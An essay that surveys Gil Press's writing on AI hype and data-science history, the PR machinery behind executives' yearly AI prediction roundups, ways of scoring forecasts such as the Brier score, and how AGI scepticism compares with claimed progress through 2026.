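# Gil Press's Forbes commentary on AI hype and executives' AGI predictions

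## Who Gil Press is and what the record shows of his views

Gil Press is a consultant and writer on the history of computing and artificial intelligence (AI). He writes for the website of the business magazine Forbes as a contributor, an outside writer who publishes under their own byline. His columns there express his own judgement, not the magazine's. They include yearly collections of executives' predictions about AI, and one from 2025 in which he asked whether AI had reached the peak of a bubble.

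This section does not draw on the Forbes columns themselves, which is an awkward gap in an account of a Forbes columnist. The sources it uses contain a fair amount about Press's career, his approach to history and how other writers have used his work, but very little about when, or whether, he expects machines to match people.

Such machines are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined the term in 2002 for the title of a book. They were among researchers who wanted to return to the original aim of AI, after decades in which the field mostly built programs for one kind of problem at a time. The paper defines AGI by the general cognitive abilities typical of humans, including abstraction, analogy, planning and problem-solving.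 By 2025 common usage had become more demanding. In a *Q&A* (2025) with the writer Max Read, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) defined AGI as a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task.

"Typical" and "any" set very different standards. A system might plan and reason about as well as an ordinary person and still fail at some things people find easy, and there is no agreed test for whether such a system counts as AGI. So two people can agree on everything a given system can do and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

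AI hype here means claims about AI's present or future abilities that go beyond the evidence for them. The term is common in arguments about AGI. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported for the news agency AFP that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saw AGI "coming into view", and that many researchers regarded such talk from company leaders as marketing spin. That complaint is about the leaders' motives rather than their evidence, and fairly often only one of the two is a problem. An executive with something to sell can be right, and a forecast made on poor grounds can still come true.

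### From market research to the history of computing

Ubiquity, an online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists, describes Press as a former research and marketing executive at the survey research centre NORC, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and the data-storage company EMC. He is managing partner of gPress, which Ubiquity describes as a consultancy for social science and market research. Foreign Policy, which has also published him, calls it a marketing, publishing and research consultancy, and mentions his two blogs, *What's The Big Data?* and *Pressed Data*.

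Neither biography mentions any research in AI. Press's senior marketing posts at two computer companies would have given him a good idea of how such companies come to make their claims, which is useful for a critic of hype. That experience would not help him much in judging what a neural network will be able to do in five years.

The best evidence of how Press works as a historian comes from a handful of posts on Ubiquity's blog in spring 2012. In *Milestones in the Evolution of "What is Data Science?"* (2012) and a follow-up a few weeks later, he told readers that he was researching the origin of data science "as a discipline and a profession". He collected milestones with their dates: uses of the term, attempts to define it, and related events such as the founding of a conference. He also asked readers to send him any he had missed.

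That April, the data-mining site KDnuggets reprinted some of the entries from Press's blog. The earliest of these in *A Very Short History of Data Science* (Press, 2012) is from 1974, when the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published *Concise Survey of Computer Methods*. Press lists the first workshop on Knowledge Discovery in Databases under 1989 and notes that it became an annual conference in 1995. He also lists a 1996 meeting of the International Federation of Classification Societies, the first with "data science" in its title.

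In a later entry, from June 2009, Press quotes the statistician Nathan Yau, who was passing on a remark by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, that statistics would be the "next sexy job" of the coming decade. In another, from May 2011, he quotes Pete Warden, who defended "data science" as a flawed but useful term and asked whether it was just a faddish rebranding of statistics. In under forty years, the list runs from a textbook, through scholarly meetings, to a job-market slogan and a suspicion of hype. Press comments little on the entries. He included Warden's question, which shows that he thought the doubt worth recording, but not that he shared it.

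Press's history is useful but incomplete, as he expected it to be. In *Data Science from 1963 to 2012*, Alvarado (2023) searched the documentary record more thoroughly and found the phrase "data science" in use more than a decade before Naur's book. A former IBM employee formed a company called Data Science Corporation in 1962. In 1963 the US Air Force set up a Data Sciences Laboratory to work on the large volume of radar and satellite signals that existing computers could not process in time. The laboratory's research included pattern recognition, machine learning and neural networks, which is surprisingly close to what data scientists do now.

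Press also made a small mistake in placing the 1996 conference in Tokyo. The published proceedings, which Alvarado lists, give Kobe. None of this discredits a work in progress that openly asked for corrections. One reader of the KDnuggets version promptly wrote in to say that the term was many years old, and supplied references. Alvarado doesn't claim to have found the first use either, and calls the surviving record probably incomplete.

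### What a chronology can show about the future

A list of this kind is useful for refuting claims of novelty. If a vendor announces a new science of data in 2012, an entry from 1974 is good evidence against the claim, and one from 1963 is stronger. The list can also show how a word's meaning has changed, so people who argue about "data science" in different decades may mean different things by it.

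In June 2012, Press turned to the history of "big data" in *How Data Became Big* (Press, 2012). He focused on past attempts to measure how fast the volume of data was growing, and cited the Oxford English Dictionary for the first use of "information explosion" in 1941. By mid-2012 he had traced the history of two fashionable terms, using much the same method for both.

Data science then became an established field, with what Alvarado describes as rapid growth in jobs and academic programmes, even though its members still cannot agree on a definition. The term "big data" faded, and Pentzold and Knorr (2024), in *When data became big*, call it an obsolete keyword. They trace a "short-lived but momentous" excitement that business insiders and IT commentators had stoked. In 2012, a reader of both chronologies would have had little basis for guessing which term would last.

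Part of the trouble is that the compiler starts from a word already in fashion and works backwards. Words that soon fell out of use never get a chronology, so there is nothing to compare with the words that lasted. An idea's long history shows that it is not new, but doesn't show how it will fare.

The other problem, which matters more for AI, is that the history of a term is not the history of the thing it stands for. Alvarado makes this point, and notes that historians often begin with words because words are easier to study. "Big data" went out of fashion as a phrase, but the data kept piling up. A chronology of "AGI" from 2002 onwards might well show a long run of premature promises. That would be a fair reason to distrust the next promise from the same people, but much weaker evidence about what the machines will do.

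Historians of AI give a reason for caution about precedent, since the more today's AI differs from earlier AI, the less we can infer from the earlier failure. A history column in the magazine Communications of the ACM says that AI began in the 1950s and 1960s with a promise that computers would quickly outstrip human reasoning. It calls today's neural networks, which train themselves on large bodies of data, a "profound break" with the methods behind earlier waves of hype. Another history column in the magazine compares the two periods. Earlier AI was mostly academic, funded by government, based on hand-written rules and seldom used outside the laboratory, while today's is mostly commercial, funded by investors and run on the platforms of the largest technology companies.

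One can do better than a list of dates by asking what caused the earlier collapses. Wilson, in *NLP Meets the World*, a paper of advice for researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) on how to talk to journalists, takes this route. Wilson relies on the computer scientist James Hendler's account of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a period when money and interest drained away. Hendler names three causes:

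- The US government had cut research funding in the 1970s, and the effect arrived five to ten years late because approved projects ran on.
- Researchers "disowned" expert systems, programs that had succeeded in industry, and turned to topics where there was less progress to show.
- Hardware became so much cheaper that it upset the balance of power within the research world.

This is more useful than a chronology because readers can look for the same causes today. The first cause fits poorly with a field that investors now fund, though investors can also withdraw their money, probably faster than a government agency would. But Wilson concedes that judging such conditions is somewhat subjective, and that it is hard to say firmly whether they hold now or soon will.

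One item in Press's posts for the ACM comes closer to his later subject, executives' predictions. Press recalled that Steve Jobs unveiled the NeXT Computer in San Francisco on 12 October 1988. A day or two later, Press watched the machine play a duet with a violinist in a packed Symphony Hall in Boston. It had an optical drive and no hard disk, and Press added in brackets that, according to Jobs, the computer of the future would have no hard disk either. Hard disks stayed standard in personal computers for roughly two more decades, and then flash memory replaced them in most laptops. Jobs was wrong about the replacement but eventually right about the hard disk. Because the remark as Press reports it has no date, it could be cited as either a correct prediction or a failed one.

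### What other writers attribute to Press

Wilson's paper also cites Press on AI, though it is easy to read too much into the citation. In a passage on unsustainable expectations, Wilson cites "Press, 2025" for the possibility of an AI bubble, meaning a level of public interest in AI that cannot last and that exceeds what the technology can do. The reference list shows that the source is Gil Press's Forbes column "Are we at peak AI bubble and the cusp of AI moment?"

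Wilson claims only that people widely acknowledge the possibility of a bubble. Wilson cites Press as an example of someone who has raised it, alongside an article in The Atlantic on a bubble in computer science, but doesn't report Press's reasoning. The title of Press's piece is a question with no answer given, though its second half, about the cusp of an "AI moment", sounds rather hopeful.

Wilson's sources for criticism of AGI are newspaper interviews with the researchers Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, an essay by Milton Mueller called "The myth of AGI", and a position paper that urges the field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. Wilson does not cite Press for this criticism. Press may still have a view on AGI, but Wilson's paper is not evidence that he is an AGI sceptic.

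Whether AI companies are overvalued is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Investors can overpay for a technology that goes on to work, as buyers of internet shares did in the late 1990s. Someone who thinks AI companies are overvalued may expect AGI in five years or in fifty, or may consider the term meaningless.

The older citations concern data science. *Data Science* (Cao 2020), a survey of the field, cites "Press 2013" and an account by the statistician David Donoho among its sources on the path from data analysis to data science. "Press 2013" is very probably Gil Press's history of the term. If so, a list that began as a blog post with a request for corrections was cited in the scholarly literature within a few years.

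An old copy of Wikipedia's article *Data science* comes closer to attributing an opinion to him. It mentions Press, "writing in Forbes", right after a sentence about critics who see no distinction between data science and statistics, which suggests that its editors thought he doubted the term. This evidence is second-hand, comes from an encyclopedia anyone can edit, and concerns data science rather than AI. The current article no longer includes the passage. At most, the passage makes it slightly more likely that Press distrusts fashionable labels in general.

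### His views on AGI

A short search found no interview, paper or published reply in which Press states a view on AGI. None of his posts for the ACM is about AGI, and the last dates from June 2012, ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

"Scepticism about AGI" can mean at least four things. A sceptic may think that the term is too vague to be worth forecasting, that present methods will never produce AGI, that they will produce it but much later than company leaders say, or only that investors are paying too much for the technology. Different evidence counts against each position. Rapid progress on hard tasks, for example, weakens the claim that present methods will never produce AGI but has little bearing on whether the term has a clear meaning. The sources above do not show which of these positions Press holds, if any, or whether he has changed his mind since 2022.

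The answers to all of this may well be in the Forbes columns. Until someone checks a particular claim of Press's against the evidence, neither the failures nor the successes of the general sceptical case can be attributed to him.

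## The yearly collections of executives' predictions

Press published at least two prediction roundups for 2020, which are articles that collect short forecasts for the coming year from many executives. InfluxData, a software company with an entry in the first, gives the article's title as *120 AI Predictions For 2020* and describes the contributors as senior executives in the technology industry. Neo4j, another software company, links to the second, dated 18 December 2019, which adds 99 predictions for a total of 219.

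Companies like to advertise this sort of coverage, so some entries also appear on the contributors' own websites. InfluxData sells a database for time series data, which are measurements with a time attached, such as a temperature reading taken every second. Its chief executive, Evan Kaplan, predicted that the spread of internet-connected devices, and of software that constantly measures itself, would "put an increased focus on time series data in 2020", and that many enterprises would realise that they "need a specific strategy for time series data".

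Neo4j sells a graph database, which stores information as a network of linked items. Its contributor, Amy Hodler, wrote about the future of machine learning and graph technology. Globality, whose software helps companies buy services from one another, posted a short text under the title of Press's column, *120 AI Predictions for 2020*. In it, Lobko (2019) wrote that AI "is revolutionizing" the buying and selling of complex business services. In another version of the page, Globality's *120 AI Predictions for 2020*, the chief revenue officer adds that AI "becomes better informed" with every interaction. Both statements are in the present tense, so nothing that happened in 2020 could have proved them wrong as forecasts.

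Three companies are a small sample of 219 entries, and probably a skewed one, since a company is more likely to post an entry that helps its sales. The match also has an innocent explanation. People who run a time series company presumably believe that time series data will matter, and they hear from customers before most outsiders do. So Kaplan may have been both sincere and right. But Kaplan would have had a commercial reason to make the same forecast even if demand had looked flat, so the forecast is weak evidence of where demand was heading.

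### How a forecast gets into a roundup

Public relations staff do much of the work behind these collections. On the blog of GoodData, an analytics company, an employee describes gathering several executives each year, choosing the best predictions and pitching them to publications. The company's predictions for 2019 ran twice in Forbes and in several trade outlets. GoodData doesn't name Press, and Forbes has many other contributors, so the two Forbes articles may not have been his.

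In a PR agency article, *Why you should start sourcing 2024 predictions now*, Emery observes that busy executives sometimes struggle to come up with original ideas on a call. Emery suggests sending them written questions instead, and perhaps drafting a few predictions for them to react to. The company can then appear in a published roundup without giving an interview. Some "executives' predictions" may therefore start with PR staff, although the executive still has to approve them.

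Williams writes more frankly in *Pitching 2025 predictions* that no one is "checking" whether the predictions come true, "so bolder is better". But the same article also tells PR staff to counsel executives on vendor neutrality and to review how the previous year's predictions turned out. Williams also complains that many supposed predictions merely state a fact or discuss a trend, a criticism that probably applies to Globality's entry.

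Emery and Williams both warn against obvious predictions. Emery's example is that AI is here to stay, and Williams's is that AI will be big in 2025. Both came true. Rejecting safe forecasts because they are dull tends to make the remaining ones less accurate overall, so a roundup may well be less accurate than what the same executives would have said in private.

According to Bennis, in *Do Year-End Prediction Pitches Still Deliver?*, a good quotation in a respected trade publication can also establish a spokesperson's reputation as an expert. That benefit comes on publication, up to a year before anybody could check the forecast, so it doesn't depend on accuracy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that in contests where only the top-ranked forecasters win prizes, people have reason to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Roundups also encourage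 bold predictions, but they don't rank forecasters afterwards, so a bad guess doesn't lead to a low ranking.

Forecasts can also affect the thing they forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. One entry among 120 surely has a tiny effect, but in the same direction, since a manager who reads that enterprises need a strategy for time series data may commission one.

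### What the collections are good for

The roundups are a decent record of what technology vendors expected, or wanted customers to believe, at the end of 2019. A historian could count the topics, see which products vendors linked to the term "AI", and compare one December with the next. Press's chronologies of "data science" and "big data" have a similar use. But a historian can't separate what vendors expected from what they were promoting, because they used the same sentences for both.

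The format is a poor test of accuracy. Neither Kaplan's entry nor Globality's gives a probability, and phrases like "increased focus" and "many enterprises" fit almost any outcome. The trade site eWeek published a batch of executives' forecasts for 2020 on 20 February, after production delays. eWeek's *Predictions 2020* (2020) described the forecasts as "still valid". That was reasonable enough with ten months of the year left, but forecasts with firm dates and numbers would have needed rechecking.

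Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about past predictions of when AI would reach milestones, which were mostly informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 such predictions, which could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. An executive predicting next year's demand for a product has an easier task than forecasting the arrival of advanced AI, and might do better.

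The roundups also don't show what Press thinks, because publishing 219 forecasts by other people doesn't mean he endorses them. He might have collected them to keep a record of the hype, or because readers like year-end lists. The companies that reposted their entries don't explain how Press chose the entries or whether he rejected any.

These collections were still appearing in January 2026, when *Twelve CEOs Share Predictions for 2026* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) summarised forecasts from the magazine Fast Company. Rick Caccia, the head of WitnessAI, expected the first major AI-driven cyberattack that year, followed by more corporate spending on security. WitnessAI sells security for AI systems, so the forecast could serve Caccia's business. But he named an event and a year, so a reader could come close to marking the forecast right or wrong once someone had settled what counts as "major".

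### ThinkML's marks out of ten

ThinkML's *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Trends Predictions made by Top Enterprise Leaders* reviewed ten predictions that executives had made for 2019, about two years after they made them, so Williams was not quite right that no one checks. The article doesn't mention Press or Forbes, so it isn't a test of his roundups, but it shows what happens when reviewers try to grade such forecasts.

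The first was by Imam Hoque, chief operating officer of the software company Quantexa. ThinkML split it into four parts and marked each out of ten:

| What Hoque expected, as ThinkML put it | Mark |
|---|---|
| AI will replace humans in operational decisions | 8 |
| "True AI" will surpass human capability | 5 |
| Senior executives will understand AI better | 7 |
| AI will cut the cost of running a business | 8 |

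The average is 7, which ThinkML reported as Hoque's score. But the reviewers said that AI had not surpassed human capability, so it is unclear what the 5 for that part measures. Hoque gave no date for it, so the reviewers could have defended either "not yet due" or, if the deadline was 2019, a zero, but neither reading justifies half marks. The 8 for replacing humans is also odd, because ThinkML's evidence was that analytical tools were helping executives make decisions. Hoque had also expected trouble with unions over job security, which ThinkML left out of the four parts even though a reviewer could have looked for it in the news.

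The other nine reviews have similar problems. Isabelle deZegher of the drug-research company PAREXEL predicted that leading firms would reverse the growth in drug development times, which had reached an average of twelve years. ThinkML gave that part of the prediction an 8 without saying whether development times had fallen. Guy Zipori of Skyline AI expected AI to reach new industries, and part of ThinkML's evidence for this was another forecast, a projection of the size of the AI market in 2025.

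Andee Harris, president of the workplace-software company HighGround, got the only perfect score, for advising companies to find out how employees felt about new technology before introducing it. The advice was sensible but contained almost no prediction. The lowest overall mark, a 5, went to Chase Buckle of GlobalWebIndex, who had said that data bought from third parties would remain key to marketing. This was one of the few cases where ThinkML cited a figure for what had happened: growth in American spending on such data had slowed from 15.7% in 2018 to 6.1% in 2019.

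The ten overall marks average 7.65, and no part of any prediction got less than 5, so the marks make everyone look like a fairly good forecaster.

More careful reviewers also have to decide whether a forecast that gets half marks counts as valid. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) scored old forecasts for accuracy on a scale with a midpoint of 0.5. Of the 43 forecasts in one group, 30 were valid if a score of exactly 0.5 was enough, and 27 if it wasn't. The choice matters little there because the reviewers reported both counts, but a reviewer who sets the cut-off after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the forecasts look better or worse, as they prefer.

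### Turning a vague forecast into a scorable one

A scorable prediction has a date and an outcome that others can check. Kaplan's forecast that many enterprises would realise they need a strategy for time series data has a year, but no one can observe a realisation, and "many" could mean fifty companies or fifty thousand. Here is one way to repair it, with every detail invented for illustration:

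> A December 2020 survey of 500 companies with more than 1,000 employees, run by a named firm that sells no databases, will find that at least 30% have a written strategy for time series data. This prediction has a probability of 0.8.

Kaplan might reasonably object that this is narrower than the original forecast. Rewriting a forecast always involves choices, so the forecaster should be the one to make them, in advance. The 0.8 is also invented and doesn't indicate how confident Kaplan was.

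Once the survey is in, anyone can work out a Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had by then argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts. One of the main difficulties, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was agreeing on a "scale of goodness". University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula now in common use:

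$$B = \frac{(p_1 - x_1)^2 + (p_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n - x_n)^2}{n}$$

Here *B* is the score, *n* is the number of forecasts, each *p* is a stated probability, and each *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. *Scoring Rules* notes that Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, so older scores can look twice as bad. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the survey finds 30% or more, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it finds less.

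Squaring the gap gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, describes a simpler rule under which your score is the probability you gave to what happened. Suppose an executive believes that the chance of an event is 0.8. Under the simpler rule, where higher is better, saying 0.8 scores 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.80, so the executive does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest answer averages 0.16 and false certainty averages 0.20.

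One score shows very little about a forecaster's skill, since an event with a probability of 0.8 should fail to happen one time in five. An average over many questions is more informative. A person who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives a score of 0.086 for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on world events. The 0.04 in the example is better than that, but any single forecast of 0.8 that came true would get the same score.

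A good score can also come from easy questions. If 29% of the companies already had a written strategy in December 2019, a forecast of 30% is a safe guess. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Gracia's company makes a tool that picks research topics likely to grow fast. Over 120 picks, random choices from all the topics it tracked would have included 1.8 fast growers on average. Random choices from the tool's shortlist would have included 26.7, so even blind picks from the shortlist would appear to beat chance about fifteenfold. A fair comparison for a roundup might be forecasts on the same questions by an informed outsider with nothing to sell.

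Gracia also looked for publishers that had judged their own past lists of emerging topics, and found no company or public programme that had. Some individuals do review their own forecasts. In the same winter as Press's 2020 roundups, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was grading technology predictions he had made on 1 January 2018, each with a date attached. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) repeats his promise to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years.

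Brooks's predictions have dates, but their wording can still be disputed. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He meant cars with no human help, but the taxi company Waymo has remote staff who can step in. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he decided to count such services anyway, and judged that the prediction would still hold. Brooks judges his own predictions and gives dates without probabilities, so a Brier score can't be computed. But the original wording is public, so anyone can challenge a ruling they think is too generous.

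## Scepticism about AI hype tested against forecasts and measured progress

Brooks is unusual among sceptics in putting dates on his doubts. Most criticism of AI hype is harder to grade, partly because critics run together four claims that can be true or false separately:

- AGI is too vague to predict.
- Executives' dates for AGI serve their businesses, and then slip.
- Past AI booms ended in disappointment, so this one will too.
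- Current methods will soon stall.

The record doesn't tie Press to any of these.

### A target with no agreed test

The complaint that "AGI" is vague is easy to support. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, traces the term to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, five years before Goertzel, Legg and Voss chose it for a book title. Gubrud meant systems that could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Voss defines it as a system that can reliably do any cognitive task a competent human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as one that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI that did most paid work better than people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it could still fail Voss's if it did badly at a cognitive task that nobody is paid to do.

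As of September 2026, experts disagreed about whether AGI had already been achieved. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it arrived with language models. He and Peter Norvig had said so in a 2023 essay, because models at the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would reason better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas today's models are trained on most of the internet. Goertzel had been using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, and said it only did things he could do himself, but faster.

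The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, sensibly avoided this disagreement in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by comparing Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten hard tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. For some tests the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had yet tried Astra on others.

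Astra's most interesting result is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects any company's model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since they also remember their earlier reasoning, but the lower score is fairer for comparing rival models. The organisation that runs the benchmark warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

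The other results are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Within days OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. As AGI Society points out, several systems together may be able to do things that no single one of them can.

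So the sceptics are right that AGI makes a poor forecasting target. But this also weakens their own case, because if nobody can tell whether AGI has arrived, they can't show that an executive's date for it has slipped or that current methods will fall short of it. Forecasters who want an answer have to ask about something narrower, such as a benchmark score, a company's revenue or the solution of a particular open problem.

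### Executives' dates for AGI

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", as TIME reported. He gave no date in that statement, so it can't be tested against a deadline. The same month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told fans to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025). At one point in 2024 he had expected AGI in four or five years, but late that year, Goldman reports, he said it might come in 2025.

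Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has kept his forecasts steadier. Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025 said that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, Amodei thought that AI more capable than everyone might be one to two years away, and imagined the country of geniuses appearing in about 2027. The earliest date had moved by roughly a year, and the rest of the forecast had hardly changed. His forecast was conditional on the exponential progress of the past decade continuing, which he called uncertain.

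Some industry leaders then backed away from the term AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people who had expected a breakthrough saw modest improvements. That summer Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but he now urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

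Some of this is surely salesmanship. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies had made big investments which "have to pay off". But commercial motives could explain the retreat from AGI claims as easily as the claims themselves, so they are little help in judging whether the claims were true. At the time, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested over $13 billion, restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. Max Tegmark, a campaigner for AI regulation, told Goldman that playing down the term helped OpenAI avoid rules.

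Causation may also run the other way. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. If so, executives are sincere in their predictions but are a biased sample of opinion.

The boldest statements came in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a press briefing for Astra and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, summed this up as "yes-ish" and concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Constantin (2026) left Brockman's qualifications out of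 the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, although Brockman also said in an interview that he personally thought "we're there".

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. He declared on 8 September that AGI had arrived, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He was referring to a model trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. The earlier one had cited the popularity of AI agents. The two announcements can hardly both be right unless Huang was using two definitions, and AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold in September.

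Executives' statements about AGI do tend to suit their businesses, but the charge that their dates slip is only partly right. Altman's date of 2025 has passed without AGI, as has the first year of Elon Musk's "2025 or 2026". Schmidt's range doesn't start until 2028, and Amodei's ends in 2030. The misses so far are of a year or two, which is a problem for anyone who based a business plan on those dates but much less than the decades many sceptics had in mind.

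### What earlier booms do and don't imply

The argument from history has a reasonable basis. For the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts to see whether a record of over-hype should make people discount new ones. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some of the optimism was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had no AI product to sell, guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years, so his forecast had slipped by sixteen years in eight.

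Many of the famous failed predictions about AI, however, are less embarrassing than they look. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations.

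Experts had also become less optimistic by 1972. In a survey that year of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty years, which meant after 2022.

The boom of the early 1980s is a poor precedent for a different reason. Muehlhauser concluded that it was mostly about expert systems, which captured specialists' rules for narrow tasks, and hardly at all about human-level AI. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Some of the products also worked. At Digital Equipment Corporation, where Press once worked, a program that helped configure computer orders was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

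This leaves the sceptic with fewer cases than the phrase "past AI booms" suggests. One boom raised hopes of general intelligence and failed, while another raised hopes of profitable narrow software, delivered some, and still collapsed. Two cases with different aims are a weak basis for a general rule about a third, but they do justify asking enthusiasts for evidence.

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls disappointment the main theme of AI's twentieth-century history, apart from the brief success of expert systems. Techniques that impressed on toy problems in the laboratory failed on practical ones. IBM later lost billions trying to turn Watson, which had won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, into a healthcare business. But Haigh says the pattern broke in the 2010s, when neural networks exceeded expectations in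 one application after another.

The early critics who look best today questioned AI's methods. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI techniques of the time in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser had expected to find the report muddled, but judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, doubted that the computers of the day were suited to recognising patterns or translating languages. He proposed looking for a different type of machine, in which groups of components would perform a function together and no single part's job would be easy to describe.

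That fairly describes a modern neural network, whose knowledge is, in Haigh's words, "dispersed over connection weights". So Shannon's doubts about the old machines do not apply to the new ones, and may even count in their favour.

### Whether current methods are stalling

Many researchers think that present methods have serious flaws. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers, including Brooks, wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

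The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and roughly a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots, so the 76% may well be a share of fewer than 475 people. AAAI warns of self-selection in the answers about embodied AI.

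Sarma and colleagues, who call the sufficiency of scaling arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, distinguish whether the current trajectory will continue from whether it leads to AGI. The 76% of respondents were answering the second question. Someone can expect years of rapid progress and still think that the final step to AGI needs a new idea. Some sceptics go further and doubt that current systems could even invent the architecture that would replace them.

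Benchmark scores have continued to rise. In mid-2022 the best model solved about half of the problems in MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. By early 2025 leading models solved about 97% of a 500-problem sample. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, compared with 25% for guessing. The best models passed 90% on its main subset in 2025. FrontierMath was released in November 2024 because the older mathematics tests had become too easy, and the leading models of the time solved under 2% of it. Leading models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

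High scores can mislead if a model has seen similar problems in training. Haigh made this objection well using the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. He altered a word or two so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six of his variants, once to a door the host had already opened to reveal a goat. The test exposed a serious weakness in the model he used. Haigh also argued that building text one word at a time works against new ideas and insights, but later results count against this. AI could not have copied the Navier–Stokes proof from a textbook, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other open mathematical problems.

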